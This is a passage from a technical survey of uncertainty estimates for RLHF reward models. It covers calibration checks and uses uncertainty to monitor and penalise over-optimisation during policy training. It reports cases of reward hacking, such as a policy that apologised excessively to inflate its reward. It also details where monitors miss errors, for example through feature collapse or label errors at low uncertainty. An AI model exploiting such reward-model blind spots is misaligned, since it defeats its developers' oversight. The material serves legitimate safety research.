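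With noise-free labels, the norm of the prediction, ‖m‖ = √(yᵀK⁻¹y), is a lower limit on the true norm, which can be any amount larger. For example, the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and labels of 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 gives a lower limit of 1.12. The true reward could equal the prediction plus 5 times the function of norm 1 that is zero at both training points and as large as possible at x = 2. The labels and the lower limit would stay the same, but the true norm would be 5.12 and the prediction at x = 2 would be wrong by 3.70.

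Engineers who use kernel methods to keep machines within safe limits have the same problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that numerical methods for estimating the norm generally yield lower bounds, and proposes assuming a limit on how steeply the function can change instead. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler offer a partial solution in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). As noise-free data become denser, ‖m‖ rises towards ‖f‖, and the theory describes how it converges when f is sufficiently smooth. They fit c₁ − c₂h^β to ‖m‖² at several fill distances h and take √c₁ as the estimate of ‖f‖.

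For sin(2πx) on the interval from −1 to 1, with a Matérn kernel of ν = 1/2, the estimated norm is 4.4986 and the true norm is 4.4988. A companion method meant to give an upper bound gave 4.4987, slightly below the true norm, although Wenzel and colleagues report that it always gave an upper bound. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that a bound extrapolated from finite data can fail. The method also needs exact values on a dense grid. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with only two points per axis would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ labels, so for a reward model the norm still has to be assumed.

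### The length scale decides what is far away

For training points 0 and 1 and the squared-exponential kernel, P at x = 2 simplifies to (1 − q)√(1 + q), where q = exp(−1/ℓ²). The table adds labels of 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1.

| Length scale ℓ | Prediction at x = 2 | P(2) | Lower limit on the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.739 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.145 | 3.4 |
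| 10 | 2.97 | 0.014 | 10.1 |

Raising ℓ from 1 to 3 cuts P(2) by four-fifths with no new data. The lower limit on the norm rises, but not enough to compensate, so its product with P(2) falls from 1.49 to 0.49. If the true reward at x = 2 were 1, the prediction would be off by 0.4 standard deviations with ℓ = 1 and by 11.7 with ℓ = 3.

The usual way to choose the length-scale ℓ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the observed labels. Two labels provide little evidence for choosing ℓ this way. If the kernel's overall scale is also fitted, the density at ℓ = 1 is only 1.16 times the density at ℓ = 3, yet the fitted standard deviation at x = 2 is 1.05 for ℓ = 1 and 0.35 for ℓ = 3.

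More data may not settle the question either. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* covers Matérn kernels in up to three dimensions, with prior variance s², length scale ℓ and smoothness ν. As labels fill a fixed region more densely, they determine the ratio s²/ℓ^(2ν) but not s² and ℓ separately. In an example with 2,000 sea temperatures, the length scale was still quite uncertain. Settings with the same ratio give nearly the same predictions inside the region but can differ outside it. With ν = 1/2, for example, s² = 1, ℓ = 1 and s² = 4, ℓ = 4 have the same ratio. Both give a standard deviation of 0.14 at a distance of 0.01 beyond the last label, but at a distance of 10 they give 1.0 and 2.0. In five or more dimensions, dense data can determine both parameters, but labels never densely cover an embedding space with thousands of dimensions.

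### When the true reward is outside the RKHS

If the true reward is not in the RKHS, its norm is infinite and the worst-case bound places no limit on the error. P doesn't change, so a monitor would still report the same small number. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function |x| has a norm of 1.53 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, but an infinite norm with ν = 3/2 because of its kink at zero.

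A reward that jumps is worse. Suppose it goes from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical answers. With ν = 1/2 and ℓ = 1, the norm is at least 2.3 if the two inputs are 0.1 apart and at least 22 if they are 0.001 apart. Wenzel and colleagues point out that this growth is easy to detect by computing ‖m‖ on larger and larger subsets of the data and checking whether it levels off. The test is much less useful with noisy labels, because noise alone makes the norm grow roughly as √n.

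Predictions can still be good when the bound no longer holds. Kanagawa and colleagues review results for true functions that are too rough for the kernel's RKHS but belong to a slightly larger one, as draws from the Gaussian process do. Kernel regression with suitable regularisation still converges to these functions at the best possible rate. A slightly wrong kernel therefore harms the error bar more than the prediction.

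### Feature collapse

A network may give nearly the same embedding to two responses that people would judge differently, a problem called feature collapse. Last-layer uncertainty can't detect this because A includes λI, so the uncertainty u for an embedding difference Δ is at most ‖Δ‖/√λ. If a correct proof and a flawed one have embeddings 0.01 apart and λ = 1, the uncertainty in their reward difference is at most 0.01, even if the training data contain no proofs.

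The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied models in which a neural network and a Gaussian process on its features are trained together. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested whether the uncertainty could distinguish its images from those in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

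| Model | Accuracy and AUROC, unconstrained network | Accuracy and AUROC, constrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SV-DKL | 93.6%, 0.498 | 95.7%, 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 93.7%, 0.876 | 95.6%, 0.958 |

A model can be accurate on familiar inputs while its uncertainty estimates are useless on unfamiliar ones. The constraint keeps distances between features roughly proportional to distances between inputs. However, the constrained models also used a different network architecture, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

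van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the collapse to a term in the training objective, log det(K + σ²I), which falls as features move closer together. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such term. But it also gives the network no reason to separate responses that the comparisons never required it to distinguish, so collapse is still plausible.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines embedding loss as the information lost when distinguishable responses share a point. An embedding fine enough to give every response its own point removes this loss, but the pooled preferences may then contain cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no scalar reward can fit.

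Uncertainty estimates can also fail without collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested SNGP, the fixed-feature approximation described earlier, on one-dimensional data with a gap. Its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was nearly as narrow as on the data, although none of the extra points lay in the gap. Last-layer uncertainty also comes from a linear model with a fixed number of features, so it can shrink in the same way.

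A team can test for collapse directly by planting errors. It takes a correct answer, makes one version with a wrong step and another with harmless rewording, and compares how far each change moves the embedding. If the wrong step moves the embedding no further than the rewording does, a low u means little for errors of that type.

### Leave-one-out errors

The cheapest numerical check uses only the training data. It predicts each label from all the others and compares the error eᵢ with the predicted standard deviation sᵢ. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, give the standard formulas, which date from 1983:

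sᵢ² = 1/[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ and eᵢ = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ/[K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The leave-one-out formulas follow from inverting K in blocks. The diagonal entry [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the reciprocal of P(xᵢ)² computed from the other n − 1 points. Dividing entry i of K⁻¹y by [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ gives the leave-one-out error at xᵢ. One matrix inverse therefore replaces n separate fits. For noisy labels, K + σ²I replaces K, and sᵢ² then includes the noise variance.

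Suppose the labels at 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 1. With ℓ = 1, the ratios eᵢ/sᵢ are −0.39, 1.57 and −0.39, and their squares average about 1, as they should. With ℓ = 3, the ratios are −11.7, 12.1 and −11.7. These are far too large, so the check rules out ℓ = 3 at this kernel scale. However, the ratios are not independent. With ℓ = 1, the kernel implies a correlation of −0.67 between neighbouring errors, so counting how many errors fall within two standard deviations overstates the evidence.

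Ginsbourger and Schärer show with an example that leave-one-out errors can mislead. They fitted a Gaussian process to ten evenly spaced points on a function that varies a lot on the left and is nearly flat on the right. The predicted standard deviation was about the same on both sides, but the true errors were concentrated on the left. The leave-one-out error at the right-hand end was large, even though the model fitted to all ten points predicted that area well.

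Clustered data cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example of 11 labels between 0 and 0.2, leaving out a point inside the cluster tests a prediction with a standard deviation of 0.14, but at x = 0.75 P is 0.82. The check could pass for every point in the cluster without testing the kernel that far from the data. Ginsbourger and Schärer extend the formulas to groups of points, and in a problem of locating a contaminant, leaving out whole clusters assessed the model better than leaving out single points. For preference data, the natural groups are comparisons that share a prompt, topic or source model.

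Comparisons don't supply the numerical labels that these formulas need, but the Laplace approximation leads to similar ones. If H is the weighted Hessian, m the fitted margin of a training pair, u its uncertainty and w = σ′(m), removing the pair gives approximately

u²_out = u²/(1 − wu²) and m_out = m − (1 − σ(m))·u²_out.

For example, a pair with m = 1 and u = 1 has a fitted win probability of 73%, which drops to 66% when the pair is left out. But the embedding was also trained on that pair, and these formulas don't change the embedding, so the check is too lenient for a neural reward model unless the team retrains the network without the left-out data.

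### Calibration on held-out comparisons

Testing on comparisons that the network never saw avoids this problem. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Comparisons are grouped into bins by predicted win probability, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean prediction and its actual share of wins, weighted by bin size. If responses predicted to win 80% of the time win only 70%, that bin has a gap of 0.10. Each pair should be included in both orders, since either response can come first.

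A low ECE is not enough. A model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an ECE of exactly zero when each pair appears in both orders, although it has learned nothing. ECE also tests the predicted probabilities and not u itself, unless u enters the prediction. One standard approximation averages the Bradley-Terry probability over a Gaussian margin with mean m and standard deviation u:

P(win) ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πu²/8)).

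With a margin of 2, the predicted probability is 88% if u = 0 and 72% if u = 3. If adjusting for u doesn't improve predictions on held-out pairs, there is little reason to trust the size of u.

Held-out pairs from the same source share the training data's gaps and the annotators' biases, so good calibration on them rules out neither.

### Calibration on shifted responses

A team can create the gaps deliberately. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates two kinds of shift. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. In a response shift, only the responses come from a different distribution, for instance because another model wrote them. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy and ECE while varying prompts and responses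 separately, including by changing their language.

Optimising a policy on the training prompts causes a response shift. The team can imitate this shift with best-of-N sampling, which picks the response that the reward model scores highest out of N. People then compare the responses picked at N = 16 and N = 256 with ordinary ones. With 200 comparisons at each N, the standard error of the win rate is at most 0.035, so a gap between a predicted win rate of 90% and an actual one of 60% would be clear. If u rises with N as this gap widens, it has some value as a warning. If u stays low while the gap widens, the embedding may have collapsed, or the annotators may have a consistent preference that the original labels did not reflect.

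Recalibrating on ordinary data is unlikely to be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on image classifiers for geospatial data, using temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant. With the constant fitted on clean images, the expected calibration error on images with heavy cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. A Gaussian process head roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. These classifiers are not reward models, and a multiplier on u is more flexible than a temperature because u can rise on unfamiliar inputs. But if u rises too little, a multiplier fitted on ordinary comparisons won't correct that.

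A shifted test set covers only the shifts that somebody thought of. RL may find responses that best-of-N would almost never draw.

### Ranking errors by uncertainty

The last check is whether u is higher where the reward model makes larger errors. The simplest way to test this is to sort comparisons by u and measure the reward model's accuracy in each fifth of the list. A team can also compute an AUROC for u as a predictor of wrong choices.

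This needs care because the reward model also gets comparisons wrong when two responses are almost equally good. These errors are mostly aleatoric, so u needn't be high for them. A fairer test compares only pairs with similar predicted margins. By the approximation above, among pairs with a predicted margin near 2, the favoured response should win 88% of the time where u is near 0 and 72% where u is near 3. With 100 pairs in each group, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 0.055, roughly a third of the expected difference, so the test doesn't need many pairs.

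In a gold-model experiment, the team can instead rank the actual errors in reward differences, which are free of label noise. The ranking should include both ordinary and shifted responses, since u may vary too little among ordinary ones for the result to mean anything. The team still needs the calibration checks, because ranking tests only the order. Multiplying every u by 10 would make every interval ten times as wide without changing the ranking result.

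### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, applied checks of this kind to four methods.

- An ensemble of 20 small neural networks, or heads, on a shared frozen embedding. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores.
- An ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters, which change the embedding as well.
- Dropout on a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons and derives a reward from how much its output probabilities have changed. Switching off random parts of the embedding 20 times gives 20 rewards, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.
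- The Bayesian linear head, which gives the last-layer uncertainty u.

The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers used the LoRA and DPO methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need a lot of compute. They tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained on Skywork (77,000 pairs) and Tulu 3 (273,000 pairs) datasets. All final results are on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons.

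Each method gives every response an interval, its score plus or minus β times its uncertainty, with β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the ensemble of heads and the dropout method. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

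RS = CT/(W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF/((1 − W) + 0.2W).

With W = 0.8, CT = 0.40 and CF = 0.02, the score is 0.42. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would be confident, so CT would be 0.80, CF would be 0.20 and the score would be 0.40. The score therefore rewards confidence heavily, and a good score doesn't prove that the uncertainty is informative.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The two methods with a frozen embedding improved substantially when they started from a Skywork reward model, and did worse than the LoRA and DPO methods when they started from a general-purpose one. This fits the argument that u is only as good as its embedding. Starting from the Skywork model also makes u harder to interpret, because A includes the comparisons used to fit the head but not the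 26 million that shaped the embedding.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose.

*RewardUQ* measures calibration with expected calibration error (ECE) and expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which is the average amount by which actual win rates fall outside the predicted bounds.

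| Models | ECE | EBCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods | below 0.10 | below 0.01 |
| All base models and datasets | typically below 0.10 | typically below 0.04 |

The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

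The EBCE figures overstate how well calibrated the limits are, because the measure penalises limits that are too narrow but not limits that are too wide. An interval from 0% to 100% for every comparison would have an EBCE of zero. Adding the two responses' widths, the double counting described earlier, widens the limits further.

The study did not optimise any policy against these reward models. The researchers assessed the uncertainty separately from the complications of RL, which they argue is a more reliable foundation than costly end-to-end experiments. The reward models were trained on other datasets and tested on RewardBench, so the prompts and responses did shift somewhat. But RewardBench's responses are fixed, and no optimiser had searched for ones that these reward models overrate.

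## Detecting over-optimisation while the policy trains

A team can calculate the last-layer uncertainty u with little compute for every response the policy generates during RL. A rise in u means the policy is producing responses whose rewards the comparisons leave uncertain, but those rewards may still be right. A monitor therefore needs a rule for raising an alarm and a way to check the alarm with new labels.

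### A monitoring procedure

1. Freeze the reward model and build A, or the weighted Hessian H, from the embedding differences in its training comparisons.
2. Take comparisons that the reward model never trained on. For each held-out response, subtract the embedding of a starting-policy response to the same prompt, and compute u for the difference.
3. Use the 99th percentile of these values as the threshold.
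4. At step 0 and then every 100 steps or so, sample a few hundred responses from the policy on prompts from the same source, and compute u in the same way.
5. Track the mean of u, the number of responses above the threshold and the mean reward.
6. Send responses with both high u and high reward to annotators, along with a random sample of the others.

A threshold taken from the training comparisons would be too low, because each training difference is part of A. With all weights set to 1, adding a difference with u = 3 to the training set lowers its u to 0.95, and no training difference can have u above 1.

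The check at step 0 matters because other models may have written the responses that annotators compared. If 5% of the starting policy's responses exceed the threshold, the policy begins partly outside the labelled data, and the team should compare later percentages with 5% instead of 1%. Keeping the prompts from one source also helps, because a new topic could raise u even if the policy hasn't changed.

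### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Suppose u for held-out responses is roughly normal with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.08, which puts the threshold at 0.49. The team samples 200 policy responses at each check. If they resemble the held-out ones, about 2 should exceed the threshold, and the chance that 7 or more do is 0.43%. The team therefore raises an alarm at 7 or more.

| Change in the policy | Rise in mean u | Expected number above 0.49 | Chance of an alarm |
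| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| u rises by 0.03 for every response | 5.3 standard errors | 5 | 25% |
| u jumps to 0.60 for 5% of responses | 2.7 standard errors | 12 | 96% |

Over-optimisation could begin with a small change in every response, such as slightly longer answers, or a large change in a few, such as a trick that works on one prompt in twenty. The mean is better at detecting the first kind of change, and the tail count is better at detecting the second.

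The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. If we treat the checks as independent, checking every 100 steps over a 1,500-step run gives a 6% chance, and checking every 10 steps gives a 48% chance. Requiring 9 responses above the threshold instead of 7 lowers the 48% to 3%.

The threshold is an estimate. With 2,000 held-out responses, the 20 highest values determine the 99th percentile, so the true share of ordinary responses above it could easily be 1.4% rather than 1%. The chance of a false alarm over 15 checks would then be about 30% instead of 6%. With 20,000 held-out responses, an equally unlucky draw would give a true share of only about 1.14%.

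These rates apply only while the policy's responses resemble the held-out ones, but RL is meant to change those responses. A policy that finds a better kind of answer may trigger the alarm while the reward model still scores it correctly. Suppose 30 of 100 runs over-optimise, and the monitor raises an alarm in 27 of them and in 28 of the 70 healthy runs. About half of all alarms would then be false, whatever the threshold's nominal error rate. Estimating this share requires training runs in which somebody also measures the true reward, because held-out data doesn't show how often healthy runs trigger the alarm.

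### A test with known rewards

Zhang and colleagues appear to have been the first to test u directly as a signal during RL. The policy and the proxy reward model both started from LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The datasets were Anthropic HH, with 170,000 pairs of assistant replies, and TL;DR, with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The gold reward model for TL;DR started from LLaMA-13B, and the one for HH started from Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-13B.

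1. They split each dataset in half and trained the gold model on the human labels in the first half.
2. The gold model relabelled that half. The researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and then mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random.
3. They trained the proxy on the new labels. It reached 69% accuracy on held-out HH pairs and 76% on TL;DR.
4. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps on prompts from the second half, with the KL penalty set to zero to provoke severe over-optimisation.
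5. Every 10 steps they logged samples from the policy, with the gold reward, the proxy reward and u for each.

On both datasets, u rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. It also generally increased during training once the two rewards had diverged. This is encouraging, especially because their version of u uses A_sum, the matrix that can miss directions in which the two responses in each pair never differed.

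Zhang and colleagues compared u with the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together roughly the size of the single 7-billion-parameter proxy. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the gap less closely than u did, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Using five such models did not fix this. They suggest that models of this size learn the preferences too poorly. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K models as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 100% for three. Averaging over a batch removes only part of this noise, because the same few models score every response.

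Zhang and colleagues also ran an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, which needs much more memory and computation. They plot its results but claim an advantage for u only over ensembles of similar total size. The experiment therefore supports u as the better signal for a fixed amount of memory, but leaves open whether a large ensemble would do better.

### How much the correlation shows

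The evidence is a correlation within a few runs, which Zhang and colleagues plot without giving coefficients. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The proxy-gold gap would correlate just as well with the number of steps completed, which can't identify the responses the reward model has scored wrongly. A more demanding test would check whether responses with higher u have larger errors within a single checkpoint. A monitor that failed this test could still help a team decide when to stop training, but not which responses to label.

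The same paper contains a probable false alarm. In an appendix, the researchers replaced u with the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process on the embeddings, built from 2,000 randomly chosen training points. On HH it behaved much like u. On TL;DR it rose substantially between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, so a team monitoring it would have been warned about a healthy policy. The researchers preferred u for this reason. However, the rise may come from the subsampling, since 2,000 points can leave gaps that the reward model's full training set may have filled. A larger standard deviation also means that the error *could* be large, so one stretch of accurate predictions doesn't prove it wrong.

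When the researchers moved on to human labels, they had no gold reward. In runs with their own training method, they watched the average uncertainty in each batch and chose a checkpoint where reward on validation prompts was high and uncertainty was not still rising. This is reasonable when nobody trusts the monitor's absolute scale, because it uses only the trend in uncertainty.

LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023, so the result needs repeating on newer models. *RewardUQ* used newer models but did not optimise a policy against them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) offers indirect support for monitoring internal vectors. It compares eight over-optimised outputs with eight normal ones and concludes that the policy's hidden states help to detect over-optimisation. But it also finds that these states change substantially between training steps, even for the same prompt and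 response. A detector built on them would need a new reference set after every update. u avoids this problem because it uses the embedding of a frozen reward model.

### Distance from the starting policy

A related detector has had a broader test on somewhat newer models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model that first compresses each prompt and response into a short vector s of 128 or 256 numbers. The training objective rewards vectors that predict the preference and penalises them for carrying other information about the text. The researchers then ran the starting policy, a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, and recorded the mean μ and covariance Σ of its vectors. For each response from the trained policy, they computed the squared Mahalanobis distance

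D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).

If the SFT vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as s has dimensions. The detector flags a response if a D² that large or larger would occur less than 1% of the time under this chi-squared distribution. The warning signal is the share of flagged responses, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

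They tested it with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 datasets. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in RL and then rose sharply. Responses that showed reward hacking (their broader term for over-optimisation) were much further from the SFT mean than normal ones. In a trial with Llama2-7B, stopping an ordinary PPO run when the signal rose gave a better policy than a KL penalty did, as judged by GPT-4.

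How the researchers identified reward hacking limits what the study can establish about u. They had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 to mark responses that were repetitive, overcautious or off-topic. Such responses look unusual almost by definition, which makes them easy for an outlier detector to flag. A fluent answer with an invented fact would meet none of these criteria, so the study can't show whether the detector would catch it.

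The 1% false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. In 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses and the 1% cut-off is 168, so the detector flags a response that is only 15% further from the mean than usual. If the estimated covariance were a quarter too small, the detector would flag about half of all ordinary responses. The researchers discard outlying SFT responses to make the rest look more Gaussian, which shrinks the estimated covariance. Setting the threshold from the quantiles of D² on held-out responses would avoid the assumption.

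Lastly, the method worked only in the compressed space. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the embedding of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so u may also be unreliable when computed from an ordinary reward model. However, their evidence is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, and it concerns outliers relative to SFT responses, whereas u uses a different reference set.

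### Distance from the labelled data

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy. The last-layer uncertainty u measures how little the labelled comparisons determine its reward. Miao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the SFT model. The average of ΔΔᵀ over comparisons is then 2Σ. With n comparisons and a negligible λ, A is about 2nΣ, so

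u(s − μ) ≈ D/√(2n).

Under this assumption, the two signals differ only by a constant, and penalising D is a form of pessimism. But the assumption fails in two ways.

The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so whatever they share because of the prompt cancels in Δ. The covariance Σ still includes that variation if Σ is computed from responses to many prompts. D can therefore be small while u is large in directions where responses vary mainly from one prompt to another.

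The compared responses may also come from a different model. In their experiments, the researchers trained the SFT model on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and the reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of responses written by another language model.

An invented example shows how much the two signals can differ. The starting policy's responses have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. Annotators made 1,000 comparisons, each between two responses that differ by (0, 1), and λ = 1.

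| Movement away from the starting policy's mean | D | u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0.03 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2.00 |

The second coordinate might be how carefully an answer cites its sources. The starting policy's answers almost never vary in this, but the comparison data include answers from a stronger model that do. A policy that learns to cite sources moves far from the starting policy but into a region with plenty of labels, so a monitor based on D would raise a false alarm. The first coordinate might be tone, which varies widely in the starting policy's answers but which annotators never had to judge. A policy could exploit a reward model error about tone with little change in D.

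One advantage of D is that it can reveal some labelling errors that u misses. If annotators consistently overrate confident wording, the labels cover that direction well, so u stays low as the policy becomes more assertive, but D rises. Recording both signals takes little extra effort, and a rise in D with no rise in u is a reason to look for errors in the labels rather than gaps in them.

### Checking an alarm

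A response with high u and high reward may be a good answer of a kind that nobody had labelled, or it may exploit an error in the reward model. Since u and the reward can't distinguish the two cases, annotators make a new comparison between the flagged response and the starting policy's response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which.

The team then compares the actual win rate with the one the reward model predicted. Some shortfall is normal even for a good reward model, because selecting high scores also selects responses whose errors happen to be positive. A control group of responses with low u and about the same predicted reward corrects for this. Suppose the reward model predicts an 85% win rate for both groups, with 100 comparisons in each. If the control group wins 80 and the flagged group wins 55, the difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 6,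 so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups win about 80, the flagged responses show only the normal shortfall, and the alarm was false.

New labels from the same annotators can't reveal an error that those annotators share. The team needs a second set of labels to find such errors, from people with more time, more expertise or the means to check facts.

| Ordinary annotators | Careful annotators | Likely explanation |
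| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer the policy's response | Prefer the policy's response | A good answer; a false alarm if u was high |
| Prefer the starting policy's response | Prefer the starting policy's response | An error in the reward model, probably from missing data if u was high |
| Prefer the policy's response | Prefer the starting policy's response | An error that the original labels probably share |

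The case in the last row can occur at any value of u, and it is most dangerous when u is low, because it then triggers no alarm. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising to inflate its reward until training collapsed. If apologies were common among the preferred responses in the comparisons, u would have been low for an ordinary apology and might have risen only once the policy's apologies became extreme.

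Errors can also occur when u is low, either because of feature collapse or because the policy has gone too far along a familiar direction. Hahami and colleagues state that variance is useful only if it tracks the true epistemic uncertainty.

The team can therefore detect missed alarms only by labelling some high-reward responses regardless of u. Labelling a control group at every check, not just after an alarm, does this. A sample of 50 low-u responses has a 99.5% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects 10% of them, but only a 39% chance for a fault that affects 1%. For the finished policy, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as held-out human judgements, because a high reward model score is not enough on its own.

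Careful labels are expensive, but a stronger language model can do some of the labelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* puts an approximate Gaussian process on a language model and sends the uncertain comparisons to such a judge. The judge may share the reward model's weaknesses, particularly if both were trained on similar text, so a team should have people check a sample of its verdicts. Several votes on each pair are also more useful here than one, because a flagged response that wins 51% of votes is a very different finding from one that wins 99%. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

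The team can also add the new comparisons to the training data. They were chosen before anyone had judged them, so the selection doesn't bias the labels. After retraining the reward model, the team has to rebuild A and set a new threshold before continuing policy training.

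## Using the uncertainty to restrain the policy

A team can use the uncertainty as an alarm that something may have gone wrong, but it can also build the uncertainty into the objective, so that the policy gains less from responses whose rewards the comparisons leave uncertain. Zhu and colleagues' regret bound requires this pessimism.

### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

The two common penalties replace the learned reward r̂ with

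r̂ − c·u or r̂ − c·u²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The linear version is a lower confidence limit. With exact labels, and with c at least as large as the RKHS norm of the true reward, r̂ − c·P can never exceed the true reward.

With c = 1, a familiar response with u = 0.1 loses 0.1 under the linear penalty and 0.01 under the squared one. An unfamiliar response with u = 2 loses 2 and 4, respectively. The squared penalty therefore barely lowers the reward of familiar responses and mainly affects unfamiliar ones.

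The formulas also differ in whether they ever stop a policy. In the earlier example, 100 training differences all equal (1, 0) and λ = 1, so u is 0.0995t at a distance t in that direction. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.3 per unit in the same direction. With c = 1, the linear penalty leaves a net gain of about 0.2t, which keeps growing as the policy moves further. The squared penalty leaves 0.3t − 0.0099t², which peaks at about t = 15, still fifteen times the length of any training difference.

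The squared penalty is more sensitive to scaling mistakes than the linear one. If the training code divides rewards by their standard deviation s, keeping the same trade-off requires multiplying the squared penalty's c by s, while the linear penalty's c stays the same. If a team builds A without the Bradley-Terry weights, u is at most about half the Laplace standard deviation in well-covered directions, so the squared penalty there is at most about a quarter of what it should be.

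Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the score instead of subtracting a penalty from it. The new score is μ/(1 + c·U), where μ is the mean estimate of an ensemble and U combines disagreement within the ensemble with disagreement among annotators. Division never turns a positive score negative, which keeps training stable. But scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so they can be negative, and uncertainty would then raise the score of a bad response. For example, dividing −2 by 2 gives −1.

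Singha's tests used small grid-worlds and simulated robots, not language models. On a 10 × 10 grid with misleading rewards at three "trap" squares, the discount cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard RL algorithm. In a separate test, estimating both uncertainties without discounting the reward reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while the full method brought them close to zero. However, one of the three simulated annotators gave erratic rewards at exactly the trap squares. The experiment was therefore built so that uncertainty was high where the reward was wrong, which nobody can arrange for a real reward model.

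### A coefficient from the KL penalty

Most researchers choose c by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues derive a value for it in a theoretical paper from June 2026. They treat the reward of each response as a random quantity with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays a price of β·KL(Q‖p) for departing from p, so the effective reward is

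min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the result follows in four steps.

1. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r)e^(−r/β). This is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of μ − σ²/β.
2. The change lowers the expected reward by σ²/β.
3. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Here that is σ²/(2β²), so the adversary pays σ²/(2β).
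4. Adding the price to the lowered reward gives μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the squared penalty with c = 1/(2β). If β is also the KL coefficient in the policy's training objective, c needs no separate tuning.

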